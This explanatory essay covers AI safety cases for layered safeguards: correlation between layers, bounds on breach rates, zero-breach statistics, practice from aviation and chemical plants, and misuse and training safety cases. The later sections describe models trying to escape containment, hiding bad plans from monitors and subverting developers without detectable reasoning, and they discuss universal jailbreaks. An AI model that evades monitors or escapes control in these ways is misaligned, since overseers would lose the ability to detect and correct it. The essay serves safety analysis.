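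A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a model won't raise the risk of a chemical attack above a certain level. The developer divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm. In a control case, the developer argues that the safeguards will prevent the harm even though the model has the skills to cause it.

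Control cases need some estimate of what a stack lets through. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Someone has to judge from test results whether they do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to use their safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, considering the controls both individually and in combination.

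### Where the independence assumption enters

Suppose a developer finds that the protected model fails to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests, as Astra did on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and that a guard classifier misses 5%. In its safety case, the developer multiplies the two rates and concludes that about 0.43% of harmful requests get through.

The conclusion can be wrong even if both measurements are right. The classifier's 5% miss rate is an average over all harmful requests, including the many that the model would have refused. The classifier could miss 59% of the harmful requests that the model answers, catch all the others, and still miss 5% overall. The stack would then let through 5% of harmful requests, nearly twelve times the developer's estimate.

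A different multiplication is always correct:

share both miss = (share the model fails to refuse) × (share of those that the classifier misses)

To get the second number, the developer has to run the classifier on the requests that got past the refusals. A developer who uses the 5% average instead is claiming that the classifier does equally well on those requests. A safety case should state that claim separately and give evidence for it. If the developer leaves it out, a reviewer may check both measurements without noticing that the conclusion also depends on this claim.

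### Limits that hold without independence

Some claims are safe even if the developer knows nothing about correlation. Suppose layers A and B examine the same requests, neither changes what the other receives, and either can block. A misses 5% of harmful requests and B misses 2%. A request gets through only if B misses it, so the stack can't let through more than 2%. It may let through nothing, if A catches everything that B misses. For any two miss rates:

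max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ share both miss ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

The left side matters only for weak layers. If A misses 70% of requests and B misses 60%, at least 30% must get past both. With more than two layers, the upper limit is still the best layer's miss rate. A developer who adds four mediocre layers to a good one can't use the layers' separate test results to claim a smaller upper limit.

The limits change if B examines only what A flags, an arrangement developers use to save computation. A request then gets through if either layer misses it.

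| Arrangement | Breach rate if misses are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers examine everything, and either can block | 0.1% | 0% to 2% |
| B examines only what A flags | 6.9% | 5% to 7% |

In the second arrangement, independence is nearly the worst case. Correlation helps because a request missed by several layers counts as only one failure. So a developer can't tell whether assuming independence is optimistic or cautious without knowing how the layers connect.

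The 2% limit also fails if one layer alters another's input. Suppose A rewrites every prompt before B reads it. The developer measured B's 2% on the original prompts, and B may do much worse on the rewritten ones. The seven-layer study found such an effect on harmless requests, some of which the full stack refused even though no layer had refused them alone.

### What a test with no breaches proves

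A developer can avoid all of this by attacking the assembled stack and counting breaches, but a count of zero only puts an upper limit on the breach rate. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of no breach in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A stack with a breach rate of 1% would therefore get through 300 trials without a breach about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A developer who sees no breaches in 300 trials can claim, at 95% confidence, that the breach rate is below about 1%.

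Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives an approximate upper limit on the breach rate. A developer needs about 3,000 clean trials to claim a rate below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to claim a rate below one in a million.

These figures assume independent trials. In the seven-layer study, the full stack around Llama 2 let through none of 300 attempts, but these were three attempts at each of 100 requests. If all three attempts at a request always had the same outcome, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the limit would be 3%. The right limit is probably between 1% and 3%, before allowing for the small number of topics in the test set.

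A new kind of attack weakens the claim more. Good results against one attack method don't guarantee good results against another, as the guard classifier's results in the same study showed. Suppose the developer has shown that breaches are below 1% for familiar attacks, and 10% of future attempts use an attack that nobody has tested. Without further assumptions, the developer can claim only that the overall breach rate is below 10.9% (0.9 × 1% + 10%).

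What counts as a trial also matters. Human attackers found one serious weakness in Anthropic's newest system in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true discovery rate could be as high as about 24 in a million at 95% confidence. But people learn from failed attempts, and a weakness that one person finds can work for everyone else and on many requests. The discovery rate per attempt therefore doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that will succeed after a weakness is found.

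### Failures too rare to measure

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing would be enough to establish very low failure rates. Systems such as aircraft controls may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait about 114 years on average to see the first failure.

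Engineers had hoped to get around this by combining several programs and assuming they fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs vote once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same run at least once in an hour is about 1.08 in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the chance anywhere from zero to about 1%. A tighter calculation lowers the upper limit to about 0.5%, since at least two programs have to fail at once. Most of the claimed reliability therefore comes from the assumption rather than from testing the programs.

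Testing may not show engineers whether programs fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million. After 100 years of testing, the engineers would still have about a 92% chance of having seen no joint failure. They might reasonably conclude that the programs are independent and underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of 1,000.

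A better model of correlation doesn't reduce the testing needed to show that the whole system meets its target. In the formula for system failure, the rate at which each pair fails together is a separate term, and it isn't multiplied by anything that would make it smaller. Each of these rates must therefore be about as low as the target for the whole system, so measuring them takes about as much testing as measuring the system directly. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove a model of joint failure but can't confirm it at such low rates. Engineers must then either accept a less demanding target or stop trying to prove the figure by experiment, and Butler and Finelli found neither option very appealing.

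Their argument applies only partly to AI. Many claims about safeguards concern rates that a developer can measure, such as one breach in 1,000 attempts, and a developer can run tests much faster than aircraft can fly. But to show that the long search from the seven-layer study succeeds less than once in a million trials, a developer would need 3 million trials without a breach, or roughly 2 billion prompts at 720 per trial. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless answer in 1,000 as a breach, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms. The result would still cover only that attack. For harms where one success is too many, testing a stack will probably never justify the breach rate that the developer would like to claim.

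### How chemical plants and reactors handle shared failures

Chemical engineers also multiply the failure rates of safety layers, but only after checking that each one qualifies as an independent protection layer. In layer of protection analysis, a standard method for judging the risk of accidents such as a tank overflow, a safeguard qualifies if it can stop the accident by itself, if it works regardless of what started the accident or which other layers have failed, and if an auditor can check its performance. An alarm and an automatic shutdown that read the same level sensor count as at most one independent layer, and as none if a fault in that sensor could start the overflow.

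Few AI layers would pass this check. A probe reads the same activations that produce the model's refusals, so the two safeguards are a little like two alarms on one sensor. A developer following the chemical industry's practice would credit the probe only for what it catches among the requests the model answers, not for its average performance.

Nuclear risk analysts include shared causes of failure among similar components in their calculations. If a reactor has two backup pumps, their model includes the probability that each fails separately and the probability that one cause disables both. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to set the probability of joint failure. Analysts estimate that probability from records of past failures at many plants, because a single plant has too few joint failures to provide a useful estimate.

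AI developers could copy this by recording which layers missed each breach and why, then pooling the records. But these records would go out of date faster than those for pumps, because a developer may replace its classifiers within months and attackers change their methods. Developers might learn little about this year's stack from last year's records.

### A safety case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. Three of the contributors were from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The developer's stack has refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, and bans for users who keep making suspicious requests.

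The developer hires a red team to try to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long the team spends getting around the safeguards. The team attacks all the layers together, except account bans. The developer then plots a curve of the time needed against the number of requests answered. Since the developer never multiplies miss rates for separate layers, the curve already reflects any correlation between them.

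Clymer and colleagues then translate time into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a person would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past them. The chance that the person succeeds at the harmful project obeys:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

Suppose a project takes 300 requests at 10 a day, and getting around the safeguards adds 60 days. Someone who works for 90 days with the safeguards in place has the same chance of success as someone who works for 30 days without them. The developer averages the chance of success over estimates of how long people are willing to keep trying, then multiplies by the expected number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model. In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk by making people give up before they succeed.

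Account bans also require an assumption about how safeguards combine. The developer doesn't ban the red team, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time that a second red team needed to get a new one. This may overstate the protection, because buying fifty accounts at once might take far less than fifty times the effort of buying one. Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust the figures for illegal strategies that the red team can't try, but this adjustment relies on judgment and doesn't test bans together with the other safeguards.

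The developer also adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data of both the assistant and the classifiers every day. This can repair several layers at once, but it leaves them with the same gaps.

The example's worst case, in which every safeguard suddenly fails, is the most useful part for a developer worried about correlation. In the simulation, somebody releases a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer any request as though it had no safeguards. With the example's illustrative numbers, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level. The developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so its safety argument holds even if the safeguards' failures are completely correlated.

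This works only if the harm takes a long time to carry out. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that someone could carry out in a few days. They also warn that the risk model is highly simplified and its inputs are very uncertain.

### Switching layers off

The main text of the example doesn't call for tests with layers switched off one at a time, discuss whether the assistant and classifiers share a base model, or mention correlation between their failures. A developer who has just tested the complete stack doesn't need any of this to know how that stack did. It becomes important when the developer replaces the protected model or one classifier, because the old result doesn't show which layer was responsible for it.

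Developers can answer that by switching layers off, but switching off only one at a time can mislead them. If two classifiers catch exactly the same attacks, switching off either one makes no difference, so a developer might conclude that neither matters and remove both. Tests should therefore also switch off pairs, especially pairs that share a base model or training data. Anthropic has done part of this work in its paper on the newer classifiers. The paper names most of the models behind the layers and compares several combinations, but doesn't report how often the layers miss the same exchanges.

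### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only one stage of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They therefore deal mainly with what a model might do by itself, such as breaking out of its test environment, and less with what users might ask it to do. The protections are alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking the containment system with versions of the model from the training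 run.

OpenAI advises that the automated graders used in training should not see the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Monitors look for signs of misconduct in that reasoning. If the graders also saw it and penalized it, the model might learn to hide bad plans instead of abandoning them. Alignment training and monitoring would then fail together.

The guidelines also add human checks, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI would also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case.

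Neither news report mentions correlation between the three protections, models shared between them, or tests with one of them switched off. News reports often leave out such details, so the omissions are weak evidence about what OpenAI does internally.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader process in which the company rightly evaluates, at each stage from training to public release, whether "the combined protections are sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. During training, teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. This reliability matters for the whole stack because a model that cheats without writing down its intention can both defeat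 its alignment training and evade a monitor.

Outside evaluators may provide better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes OpenAI's agreements with four organizations. Their first assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but complains that they don't get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

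Apollo's claims show how the evidence in a safety case can fail from a common cause. If a model can subvert its developers without leaving detectable reasoning, then clean tests and a clean record of internal use are both much less reassuring. A reviewer who counted the three claims as separate evidence would make the same mistake as a developer who multiplied the miss rates of three related layers.
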